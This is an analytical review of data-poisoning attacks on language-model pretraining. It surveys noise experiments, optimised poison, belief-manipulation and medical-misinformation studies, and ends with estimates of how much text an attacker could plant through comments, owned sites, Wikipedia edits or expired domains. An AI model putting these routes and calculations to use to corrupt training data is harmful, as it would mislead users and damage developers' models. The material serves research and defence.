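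Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could do the same by putting the name of the source, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of every page. Their marker separated useful text from filler perfectly, whereas Common Crawl covers tens of millions of domains, most of mixed quality. Source names would help against poison on an attacker's own site if that site supplied enough pages for the model to learn what its name indicates. They would not help against a poisoned comment under an article on a respected site, because the comment would carry that site's name.

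This experiment trained very small models (at most about half a billion parameters) only on biographies, with a filler share of 87.5%. Its results are weak evidence about the effect of a 0.1% poison rate, but they are more relevant to the uncurated web, where useful pages may be a minority.

### Poor text from the real web

Random tokens and invented biographies are easy to control but don't resemble most low-quality web pages. For a more natural test, Guo and colleagues scored 3 million FineWeb documents by how badly another language model predicted them, then trained on 660 million tokens from either the best-predicted or the worst-predicted third. The worst-predicted third contained more bank-branch addresses, event listings, boilerplate and scraps of adverts. The warm-up lowered the loss in both cases, and by more on the worst-predicted text. But that third probably also included some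 good pages on unusual subjects.

Social media posts are easy to read but often contain little information. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) describes a pilot study in which researchers continued pretraining existing models on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk as either short, popular posts or sensationalist ones. The models became worse at reasoning and at understanding long texts, followed ethical norms less, and showed more undesirable personality traits. Later tuning didn't fully undo the damage at the scales the researchers tried.

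Continued pretraining on these posts is a harsher test than adding them to a new corpus, because the model sees them last and without trillions of tokens of other text mixed in. The study therefore shows that ordinary text can damage a model when there is enough of it, but it does not show that the few social media posts in a normal corpus do so.

The researchers suggest screening posts by how much engagement they get, but a pipeline that works only with extracted page text may not have that information.

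### Why the results differ

The four controlled experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Source | Bad text | Highest share | Tokens read per parameter | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | Long runs of random tokens | 20% | About 1,600 | Loss up about 1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Whole random sequences | 50% | 2–8 | Loss up about 5% |
| Zhang, Garg and colleagues | Random tokens inside real documents | 70% | 1–11 | Training fails |
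| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 87.5% | Varies with the number of facts | 20 times fewer facts stored |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Loss is averaged over every token, and most tokens are common words and grammar that a model learns early. If, for illustration, 1% of tokens expressed rarely mentioned facts and bad data raised the loss on those tokens by 1 nat, the average loss would rise by only 0.01 nats, even though the model had become much worse at recalling those facts. Ru and colleagues and Guo and colleagues could therefore have found small effects on loss in models that stored noticeably fewer facts. Biographies full of random facts measure that recall directly.

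The harm also depends on how easily a model can recognise the bad text. A few random tokens in a row are enough to reveal gibberish, while a false biography looks just like a true one. The special token is the most direct evidence, because it removed most of the harm without changing the filler. Unfortunately for developers, their filters most reliably remove the text that models already tolerate best.

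Ru and colleagues found that noise from a narrow part of the vocabulary was less harmful than fully random noise, but Zhang, Garg and colleagues found that narrower noise made training diverge more often. Ru and colleagues used 5% noise in separate stretches, while Zhang, Garg and colleagues used 55% noise inside real documents. Noise that is easy to learn may do little harm to the final model but still make training less stable.

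None of these experiments tested bad text at less than 1% of the tokens, the range to which nearly any outside attacker would be limited. At 1% noise, the only figures Ru and colleagues report are for classifier accuracy, which was 0.1 points higher than the clean model's with the linear classifier and 0.5 points higher with the more complex one.

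## Poison computed to do the most damage

The researchers in those experiments used whatever bad text they could easily produce or collect. An attacker who could calculate which data does the most damage might need much less of it. Researchers have made such calculations for more than a decade, mostly for small classifiers, models that sort examples into categories.

### Choosing data by its effect on training

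The calculation has two levels. At the lower level, the developer trains a model on clean data C and poisoned data P. At the upper level, the attacker looks for the P that makes the trained model worst on other clean data:

maximise L_val(w*) over P, where w* minimises the training loss on C and P together.

Here w* stands for the trained parameters and L_val for their loss on clean validation data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds.

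The attacker controls the model only through the data. To improve a poisoned example z, the attacker has to know how a small change in z would alter the clean loss after training. For n training examples, the chain rule gives

dL_val/dz = −(1/n) × ∇L_val · H⁻¹ · ∂∇ℓ(z)/∂z.

From right to left, the factors measure how the example's push on the parameters changes, how far the trained parameters move in response, and how that movement affects the clean loss. H is the curvature of the training loss, called h in the earlier one-parameter bowl.

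Suppose a model has a single parameter, which training sets to the average of 100 numbers. The 99 clean numbers average zero, and the attacker supplies the last one, z. The parameter becomes z/100, and the clean loss (half the squared error) rises by ½(z/100)². With z = 10,000 the rise is 5,000, and if z has no limit, neither does the damage from this one example. If the developer discards every number outside the range −3 to 3, the attacker can raise the loss by at most 0.00045.

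### Small classifiers and certified limits

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Each model was trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits. The attacker, who knew all the training data, took an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the error on 500 validation images, updating the trained model after every step. In the example runs, one such image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, though results varied a lot between runs.

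A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, because someone else may find a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated a ceiling on the damage from any attack. Their developer deletes outliers and trains on the rest. For any fixed model θ, the ceiling is

U(θ) = (average clean loss of θ) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any example that passes the filter),

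where ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. Training looks for the model with the lowest total loss, so it can't end up with a higher total than θ has. If θ has an average clean loss of 0.02 and never loses more than 0.2 on an example that passes the filter, 30% added poison can't push the clean loss above 0.08. The ceiling is approximate, since it assumes that loss on new data matches loss on the clean training data and that the filter removes few important clean examples.

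Two image datasets were very robust when the filter knew the true average of each class. With 30% poison, no tested attack raised the error above 4%, and the certified upper bounds were 7% and 10%. But real developers don't know the true averages. When the filter estimated them from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift the estimates so that the filter accepted worse examples, and the error rose to 40% on one dataset and 22% on the other. Both datasets remained safe at 5% poison or less.

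Text was much easier to attack. On 25,000 IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even with the ideal filter. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive, so the attacker had many ways to build harmful examples that the filter accepted.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed to get past five kinds of outlier detector. With 3% poison, the attacks raised the error on the same reviews from 12% to 29%, and the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%. One method placed poisoned examples close together, so that a detector looking for isolated points would not flag them. Another started from a bad model that still fitted its training data well, then found examples that would steer training toward that model.

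These results don't carry over easily to web text. The attacker knew the test set, the clean training data and the training procedure. The classifiers represented each document only by which words it contained, so the poison didn't have to form sentences. The poison also consisted mostly of copies of a few distinct examples, and deduplication would delete most of those copies from a web corpus.

### Attacks on neural networks

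The attacks on small classifiers relied on a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The certified limit on the damage doesn't hold for neural networks either, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

Lu and colleagues adapted the two-level method to neural networks in 2022. Their attack, TGDA, trains a second network to generate poisoned images in batches. With 3% poison, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, by 5.54 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Giving the same share of images wrong labels lowered accuracy by 0.16 points. TGDA took 162 hours on eight processors. An older attack took 2,153 hours on a smaller network for handwritten digits and lowered its accuracy by only 0.09 points.

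Lu, Kamath and Yu did much better a year later with a method called gradient cancelling, described in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). They made a bad model by altering a good one's parameters directly, then searched for poisoned examples whose gradients on the bad model would cancel those of the clean data, so that training would leave its parameters unchanged. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The amounts of poison are relative to the clean data, so 100% means that half the training set is poison.

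| Model and data | Clean accuracy | TGDA, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 10% | Gradient cancelling, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

Part of the gain came from poisoned digits with pixel values that real images can't have. Limiting the pixels to the real range cut the convolutional network's accuracy loss at 3% poisoning from 9.6 points to 5.9. Sever, a defence that removes examples with unusual gradients, reduced it further to 4.4.

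An attacker on the web would care most about the lowest amounts of poison. In a separate test at 0.8% poison, the convolutional network lost 2.8 points of accuracy, so below 3% the damage shrank almost in proportion to the poison. If that trend continued, 0.1% poison would lower accuracy by about a third of a point. This is a rough extrapolation from one small network, and better attacks may do more damage. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports outperforming existing accuracy-degrading attacks by an order of magnitude.

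### Which bad models an attacker can reach

Some bad models are out of reach however cleverly the attacker chooses the data. Training can settle on a model w only if the average pulls on its parameters cancel:

(1 − ε) × g_clean(w) + ε × g_poison(w) = 0,

where ε is again the poison rate, the attacker's share of all the training data. If the poison can pull only so hard, a small share of it can't balance a strong pull from the clean data.

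Lu and colleagues worked out this limit for a classifier with two classes and the usual logarithmic loss. A very bad model makes confident mistakes, so the clean data push its weights to shrink. The poison has to push them to grow. An example that the model gets right with a score of m pushes by m/(1 + e^m), which is the score times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. That push is never more than 0.278, which it reaches at a score of about 1.28. The poison must therefore amount to at least

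τ = G / 0.278 ≈ 3.6 × G

relative to the clean data, where G is the strength of the clean data's push. If G is 0.3, the attacker needs more poison than there is clean data. If G is 0.003, about 1% is enough. Regression models, which predict a number, have no such limit, because one example can pull arbitrarily hard, as in the averaging example.

For the models in the table, τ was between 0.98 and 1.29, so fully reproducing the bad models required about as much poison as clean data. But the convolutional network lost 20 points with a tenth of that amount. The threshold applies only to one bad model, and an attacker who uses less poison can still do a lot of damage.

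The guarantee is also weaker for models with many classes. The figures for τ use the two-class constant because it predicted the experiments better, but the proven threshold is about 4 times lower with 10 classes and 11 times lower for TinyImageNet. A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so with Beam's 151,936 tokens the same formula gives a threshold about 31 times lower than with two classes and would rule out much less. For neural networks, there may be no set of examples that produces the bad model even above the threshold.

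### Unlearnable data

Some researchers use the two-level method to protect data. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) describes adding invisible noise to pictures, such as photographs of faces, so that nobody can train a useful model on them. The noise minimises the training error, which makes the pictures so easy to fit that the model learns little from their real content.

The protector usually alters the whole training set, which corresponds to ε = 1. The clean data's term then drops out of the balance equation, so nothing offsets the poison. An outsider who adds text to a web corpus never reaches ε = 1. Lu and colleagues point out that these protection methods lower accuracy noticeably only when a large share of the data is altered, sometimes more than half. They also cite criticism that the methods give "a false sense of security".

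Researchers have extended the idea to text. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes a method that uses a gradient-based search to find harmful word changes, then extracts simple patterns from them that users can add to their own text. In text classification and question answering, the patterns also worked on models that the search hadn't used. *TextCloak* (2026) trains a language model to rewrite whole datasets in natural language, rewarding it more the worse another model performs after simulated fine-tuning on the result. The rewritten text impaired fine-tuning of nine large language models on six datasets. This is good evidence that computed poison can be readable, but only when it fills a small fine-tuning dataset.

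### Why nobody has shown this in pretraining

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to compute text that lowers a language model's general quality through pretraining. The closest studies each cover only part of this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which describes its pretraining experiments as the largest of their kind, planted backdoors rather than trying to lower general quality. Halder and colleagues measured general damage but did not optimise their poison.

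*Winter Soldier* (2025) computed poison for pretraining by searching for tokens that affect a model's parameters in a similar way to training on a secret prompt and its answer. A model trained on these tokens can learn the answer even though the secret pair never appears in the data. This is still a kind of backdoor, which clean text does little to counteract.

One obstacle to computing poison that does general damage is that an outsider doesn't know the model. The poisoned text has to be online before the crawl, when the developer may not have chosen the model's design or data mix. The attacker could optimise the poison against a smaller stand-in model and hope it also works on the real one. For models with open data, the attacker can also study the sources and filters, but according to Graf and colleagues, nobody has yet analysed how much that helps.

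Even one pretraining run takes a lot of computation, and an optimised attack has to estimate again and again how each word affects the result of training. Engstrom and colleagues have made it much more efficient to calculate gradients through a training run, so computation may become less of an obstacle. The formula with H⁻¹ also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which pretraining normally doesn't. More exact methods still work only at tiny scale. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), for example, tests its solution on regression models with 100 training points.

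The share of the data an attacker can control is a harder limit. Researchers usually add 3% poison in image experiments, which would be about 170 billion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix. A fixed percentage may also do less harm as the corpus grows. When Lu and colleagues repeated two older attacks on increasingly large sets of digits, always with 3% poison, the attacks became less effective.

Finally, the poison has to be text that passes the filters. An attacker can change a pixel slightly or make it unnaturally bright, but a search for poisoned text has to choose among whole tokens, and the most damaging combination may be gibberish that a quality filter would delete. Requiring fluent text leaves fewer choices, and a developer who rewrites web pages before training would probably also destroy any effect that depends on exact wording.

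## Fluent text that is false or broken

False sentences in ordinary English can be written without a computer search, and they often get past filters and rewriting. A model can learn to keep random characters apart from real text, but false sentences affect it differently. If "The bridge opened in 1951" appears on one page and "The bridge opened in 1931" on another, the text before the date is the same and doesn't show which page is wrong.

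### When true and false mentions compete

Suppose that web pages always state the opening year of a certain bridge in the same words. T pages give the true year and F pages give one particular false year. After "The bridge opened in", the ideal predictor described earlier gives the true year a probability of

T / (T + F).

The false pages raise the predictor's loss on the year in a true sentence from zero to ln(1 + F/T), where F and T are the numbers of false and true pages.

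| True mentions | False mentions | Probability of the true year | Added loss per true mention | Added loss over all true mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 90.9% | 0.095 nats | 95 nats |
| 5 | 100 | 4.8% | 3.04 nats | 15 nats |

In the first case, the model's most likely answer is still correct, though its probability is slightly lower. In the second, the false year is 20 times as likely as the true one, so a user who asks about the bridge will almost always get the wrong answer.

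The two cases rank in the opposite order by held-out loss on clean text. The first fact appears there 200 times as often as the second, so its small loss per mention adds up to about six times the second's total. A multiple-choice test would miss the first case, because the right answer still scores highest, and would catch the second only if it included a question about that bridge.

The second case also overstates how much knowledge the attacker has destroyed. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), how well a model recalls a fact depends strongly on how often the fact appears in its training text. A model that had read the true year only five times might not have known it even without the attack. The false pages would then have made the model confidently wrong about something it would not otherwise have known.

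Models learn common human errors in the same way, without an attacker. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around popular misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given a model's training text. Making a model larger doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a better predictor also imitates the errors in its training text more closely.

### Whether real networks follow the frequencies

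The ideal predictor weighs statements by how often they appear, regardless of whether they are true. A real network might favor true statements if they fit together better than false ones. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using mathematics because the right answers are known.

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained either random errors or a single false rule applied to every problem of the same type. Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total probability it gave all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%.

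With random errors, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%. With the consistent false rule, it gave 49%, and smaller models gave slightly less, mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter. Under this rule, the models showed no preference for the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%.

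Random errors did less harm partly because they conflict with one another. If the 100 false pages about the bridge gave 50 different years, two pages each, each false year would have a probability of 1.9%, and the true year would again be the most likely answer, at 4.8%. In Krestnikov's tests on new problems, models trained with random errors solved 53%, and models trained with the consistent rule solved 36%. Ordinary mistakes on the web are more like the random errors, while a campaign that repeats one claim is more like the consistent rule.

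The pattern also held on real text. Krestnikov made a second version of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, always replacing one country with another, such as France with Japan. Models trained on equal amounts of the original and altered versions preferred the true paragraph in 46–49% of comparisons.

These results come from one author's preprint, mostly about artificial problems. Krestnikov has withdrawn several claims from an earlier version after better controls failed to support them. Models also somewhat favored correct solutions over a different kind of consistent error, which changed only the first multiplication in each solution, for reasons the paper leaves open. However, the main contrast also appeared in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

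*Layer of Truth* (2025) studies existing models that continue pretraining on poisoned text. It similarly argues that misinformation differs from random noise because it keeps reinforcing one plausible association, and that training to predict the next token may amplify this.

### Planted comparisons

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted false claims during pretraining. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 data, at a poison rate of 0.1%. Three of their four attacks were backdoors. The fourth, which they called belief manipulation, had no trigger and aimed to change what the model tells every user.

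The researchers chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 pairs for factual comparison. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers, of which 40 went into the training data and 10 were kept for testing. The planted answers for each pair always favoured the same item. In the factual pairs this was the wrong one. For example, Mont Blanc was given as taller than Mount Everest, and a hippopotamus as heavier than an elephant.

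After pretraining, the researchers turned the models into chatbots by training them first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. After both stages, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

A model could come to favour Mont Blanc even though many clean pages give the height of Everest, because few pages compare the two mountains directly and models often fail to connect separate statements during training. *Language Model Behavior* cites a finding that pretraining on "A robin is a bird" didn't make a model more likely to predict "Robins can fly". In the formula for the bridge, T counts only the true statements that compete in the same context, so T can be small for a direct comparison even when the subject is famous.

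The experiment also used a lot of poison per claim. If the 100 pairs shared the budget equally, each pair had about a million tokens but only 40 different exchanges, so every exchange must have appeared hundreds of times. Deduplication would delete most of these copies if each were on its own page.

Graf and colleagues repeated the test at lower poison rates and with three pairs of rival firms from the same list. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one firm and put 40 of them in the training data. They trained a separate model for each combination of pair, poison rate and text format. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on web text from Dolma 3, with about 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's firm than to the same answer with the names swapped.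 Clean models did so 52–55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points chat-format poison added to this rate.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
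| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At 0.001%, the effect grew with model size, but the larger models also trained on more text and therefore more poison. That percentage was about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. At similar amounts of poison, the difference mostly disappears. The smallest model moved 9.5 points after about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the largest moved 11.2 points after 520,000. At ten times those amounts, they moved 18.6 and 18.7 points. The match is rough, since the 150-million-parameter model moved 16 points after about 600,000 poisoned tokens.

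So the number of poisoned tokens seems to have mattered more than their share of the training data, as with the backdoor planted by 250 documents. The formula for the bridge suggests why. Clean text rarely compares Citroën's roadside assistance with Renault's, so the attacker writes nearly all the sentences that do, and adding clean text on other subjects hardly changes that. A false claim about a question that clean text rarely covers therefore behaves much like a backdoor, with the question as the trigger.

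Instruction tuning on poison-free example conversations, which trains a model to follow requests, removed much of the effect. At a poison rate of 0.1%, Graf and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. At lower rates the largest model kept about a fifth of the effect, but those effects were only two or three points, or one or two of the 60 test questions.

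Part of the drop may come from the test format. The researchers tested the untuned models in the same format as the poison, but the tuned ones in the format of the tuning conversations. Text with no chat labels, which looks most like an ordinary web page, moved the largest untuned model by 18.2 points but the tuned version by only −0.3.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that the bias lasted through a longer tuning process in larger models, although they used less poisoned text per claim than Graf and colleagues did in their largest runs. The two studies used different tuning data and questions, and neither tested what makes a planted belief last. Developers can't rely on tuning to remove a planted belief.

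### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*), Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile with medical misinformation that a language model had written. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to make harmful medical errors.

Secondary accounts report different figures for the effect. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives a 4.8% rise in harmful answers at this poison rate. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, says that over 7% of the answers were harmful. The figures may come from different models or measure different things.

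A poison rate of 0.001% is easy to misread, because the poison was all about medicine. If a subject makes up a share s of the clean corpus, and all the poison is about that subject, the attacker's share of the text on it is

ε / (ε + s).

The narrower the subject an attacker targets, the less useful the overall poison rate is for judging the harm. If medical text made up 1% of a corpus, medical poison at 0.001% of all tokens would be 0.1% of the medical tokens. If legitimate text on a subject made up only 0.001% of the corpus, the same amount of poison would be half of all the text on that subject.

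According to Kowatek, the models also gave more harmful answers on medical topics that the researchers hadn't targeted. This matters for indiscriminate poisoning because it is the only sign in these studies that false claims do damage beyond their own subject. The simple formula doesn't predict this effect, since a lie about one drug never appears in the context of another. The poisoned text may have taught the models to give bad medical advice in general. As far as these accounts show, the harm didn't spread beyond medicine.

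The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. The researchers proposed checking a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. The check protects users but doesn't repair the model, and it works only when the database contains the relevant facts.

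### Code that looks right

The code that Poison Fountain supplies is also fluent but faulty. Nobody appears to have published a direct test that adds subtly wrong code to a pretraining corpus and compares the result with a clean run. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code, and note that few studies change one property of a dataset while keeping everything else constant.

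The closest evidence concerns code that is plainly broken. In a controlled pretraining experiment described by He and colleagues, removing code that doesn't compile made the model's own code correct more often. In another comparison, removing syntax errors reduced invalid output only from 7.13% to 6.68%. Such errors are the easiest kind to find, because a program can detect them without knowing what the code is for.

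Automated code checkers can miss subtle errors. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) describes running one such checker, Semgrep, on about 4.4 million functions and then fine-tuning an existing code model on them. Semgrep looks for syntax errors and known bad patterns, so a function that runs cleanly but returns the wrong total would pass. Catching this error would require tests for that particular function, and most code on the web comes without any.

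*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) looked at real bugs that have a corrected version and checked which of the two versions appeared in the models' training data. Overall, the data contained fewer of the bugs than of the fixes, yet the models tended to write the buggy version. A model was much more likely to reproduce a bug when the bug was in its training data, while having only the fix there helped only a little.

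This looks worse than the formula for the bridge would predict, but the study didn't plant the bugs, so other differences between the examples could be responsible. The researchers suggest, for instance, that human errors may be natural things to write. A score based on the probability of the least likely token consistently favoured the corrected code, even when the models mostly wrote the bug. A developer who measured harm only by probabilities could conclude that the model had learned the right version.

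Some faulty code was correct when it was written. One example, from He et al., is urllib2, a Python 2 library that doesn't exist in Python 3 but that models can still copy from old programs. Web corpora therefore already contain a great deal of code that fails today, and an attacker's bugs would add to it.

### Whether damage on chosen subjects adds up

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general could try to poison very many subjects at once. The formula for the bridge limits how much this can raise the clean held-out loss. For a fact with T true mentions and F false ones, the added loss over all the true mentions is T × ln(1 + F/T), which is never more than F because ln(1 + x) is never greater than x. Each false mention therefore adds at most one nat to the total, however the attacker chooses the subjects.

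Most tokens in a fluent false sentence are ordinary English, and the average loss over the corpus can't rise by more than the share of tokens that are false. If 0.1% of the corpus is poisoned and one in 20 of the poisoned tokens is false, the loss rises by at most 0.00005 nats, far below what a developer could detect. Scrambled text can have a higher share of wrong tokens, so by this measure fluent false text is a weak form of indiscriminate poison.

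The same poison could still make the model wrong about many facts. An attacker who supplied 0.1% of the Olmo 3 mix, or 5.9 billion tokens, and used 100 mentions of 50 tokens each for every false claim could target about 1.2 million facts. If each fact had only five true mentions, as in the second row of the table, the model's most likely answer would be wrong for all of them, yet the average loss would rise by about three millionths of a nat.

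Whether this counts as general decline depends on what the model is used for. People who use it for common knowledge, grammar or everyday reasoning would notice nothing, while those who ask about small towns or obscure species would often get false answers. A clean model probably couldn't have answered many of those questions correctly either. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can find a million such facts and write about all of them, and that the model learns each claim from 100 mentions.

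The limit applies only to a predictor that learns the frequencies perfectly. Real models have limited capacity, and bad text can harm them more than its share of the training data would suggest. The experiments with filler biographies and repeated text showed this, but at much higher rates of bad text.

Neither of the two studies that checked for a general decline on standard benchmarks found one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw no significant differences on eight benchmarks at a poison rate of 0.1%. But their models had trained on only about 5% of the full Dolma corpus and were weak even without poisoning. The unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model scored 53% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 55% on Winogrande, a two-choice test. Both scores are barely better than guessing, so they had little room to fall. On ARC Easy it scored 59%, compared with 73% for a fully trained model of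 the same size. These benchmarks could have revealed only a large decline.

The medical benchmarks are more informative because they covered the field that the researchers had poisoned, and scores still did not change. But exam questions mostly ask about well-established facts and offer a few fixed answers, and true mentions of such facts greatly outnumber false ones. Free-form answers, which the researchers judged for harm, give a model more room to repeat a rare claim. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model repeats false claims on the subjects an attacker chose. These studies found no general decline, but they tested only a few deliberately narrow attacks, none of which spread false claims across thousands of subjects.

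### Floods of machine-written text

An attacker could use a language model to write as many false or empty pages as needed. Causing model collapse this way would take several rounds of training, in which each new model learns mainly from the output of the one before. A model's output is a finite sample, and rare things tend to be missing from it. If each document has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a phrase, a collection of 10,000 documents will lack it 37% of the time. A model trained only on a collection without the phrase can't pass it on, so each generation loses a little more.

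Machine-written text that an attacker adds to a corpus doesn't remove the human text. If it made up 1% of the tokens and never used the rare phrase, the phrase would become 1% rarer, and the next model could still learn it. The harm would be the dilution and false claims already described, in proportion to the poison rate. Collapse would require machine text to displace most human text over several generations of models. Publishers and ordinary users who fill the web with generated pages are more likely to cause that than any single attacker.

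Developers already train on pages that a language model has rewritten, so machine-written text isn't harmful in itself. But developers choose the source pages and the instructions, whereas an attacker's pages could contain nothing useful or be wrong. Filters and deduplication are weak against fluent, varied text, so an attacker who publishes many such pages is limited mainly by how many of them a crawler collects.

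## How much text an attacker would have to place

Planted text can do general damage only if enough of it is crawled and survives curation to make up a noticeable share of the corpus. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a little more than several 2026 models used, a poison rate of 1% would require 150 billion of the attacker's tokens to survive, and 0.1% would require 15 billion. The estimates below combine measurements from different pipelines, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

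### Comments on other people's pages

The planted comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues average 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. A poison rate of 1% would therefore take 3 billion surviving comments. The number of crawled pages the attacker would have to try is

pages = ε × D / (t × p),

where D is the size of the corpus, t the number of tokens per comment and p the inclusion probability. With the measured p of 0.13%, the answer is about 2.3 trillion pages. A monthly crawl holds about 2.16 billion, so the attacker would need more than 1,000 crawls, or about 90 years' worth. Even the whole archive, which Common Crawl puts at over 300 billion pages, is almost eight times too small.

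Most of those 2.3 trillion pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 76 billion comments, which is still about 1,000 for every open page in a crawl.

Suppose instead that the attacker placed one comment on every open page in one crawl. About 2.9 million comments would survive, or 145 million tokens, for a poison rate of 0.001%. The twelve archives that Common Crawl released from November 2025 to October 2026 hold about 25.9 billion pages, and one comment on every open page in all of them would raise the rate to about 0.011%. Both figures are overestimates because they assume that no site moderates comments. The yearly figure also counts the same page again each time the crawler returns to it, although deduplication would remove most of the repeats.

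Posting more comments per page doesn't solve the attacker's problem. To reach 0.1% from one crawl, the attacker would need about 100 comments on every open page. Those comments would total about 5,000 tokens, while the average web page in the Olmo 3 mix has about 1,400. The survival rates come from pages on which other people wrote nearly all the words, so they would no longer apply to pages made up mostly of the attacker's comments.

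### Pages the attacker owns

Attackers can write whole pages on their own sites, so each page that survives filtering adds more poisoned text. If each page has 1,400 tokens, 9% of pages survive (about the share of ordinary pages that would pass filters like Olmo 3's), and the crawler takes 65 pages from each domain (the average in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive), one domain contributes about 8,000 tokens per crawl. A poison rate of 1% would then take 18 million domains, more than half of the 33.1 million in that archive, and 0.1% would take 1.8 million.

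This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. About 21,000 domains would be enough for 0.1% if half the attacker's pages survived and the crawler took 1,000 pages from each domain (the ceiling for new domains in 2022), but both assumptions favour the attacker.

The 56 million pages in the 2017 spam cluster would have added about 7 billion tokens, or 0.05% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, if they were of average length and survived at the average rate. Link spam probably survives less often than average, and Common Crawl has since tightened its limits. Still, a large network of sites is the only route described here that could plausibly bring an outsider near 0.1%.

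### Wikipedia edits and bought domains

Wikipedia is easier to estimate because its size limits how much text an attacker could place there. If the corpus contained as much Wikipedia text as the Olmo 3 mix does, an attacker who replaced every word of the 6.5% of articles that Carlini and colleagues estimated could be poisoned would supply 154 million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. Replacing all of Wikipedia would supply only 0.016%.

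The best available figures for bought domains are for Falcon RefinedWeb. Expired domains held 0.24% of its entries, and domains costing $1,000 in total held at least 0.02%. The following estimates assume that the crawler returns to all these addresses and that the new text passes curation as often as the text it replaced. If the developer used only crawls made after the purchase, the poison rate would be 0.02% for the cheap domains and 0.24% for all the expired domains. If only a tenth of the corpus came from those crawls, the rates would fall to 0.002% and 0.024%.

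The table puts the four routes side by side.

| Route | What the attacker manages to do | Surviving tokens | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | One on every open page in one crawl | 145 million | 0.001% |
| Own pages | 10,000 domains at average rates, one crawl | 82 million | 0.0005% |
| Wikipedia | Replaces all text in 6.5% of articles | 154 million | 0.001% |
| Bought domains | Spends $1,000, a tenth of the corpus is recent | 300 million | 0.002% |

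Even if an attacker combined the routes or kept going for a year, the total would probably stay around 0.01% or below. Reaching 1% would take about a thousand times as much text as most of these rows provide.

### What the damage costs in time

A developer can make up for poison that only dilutes the data by training for longer. To read the same amount of clean text at poison rate ε, the model has to read

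1/(1 − ε)

times as many tokens. At 10% that is 11% more computation. The next table applies the formula to a run of four weeks, slightly longer than Reflection's run for Beam.

| Poison rate | Extra computation | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 3.1 days |
| 1% | 1.0% | 6.8 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 40 minutes |
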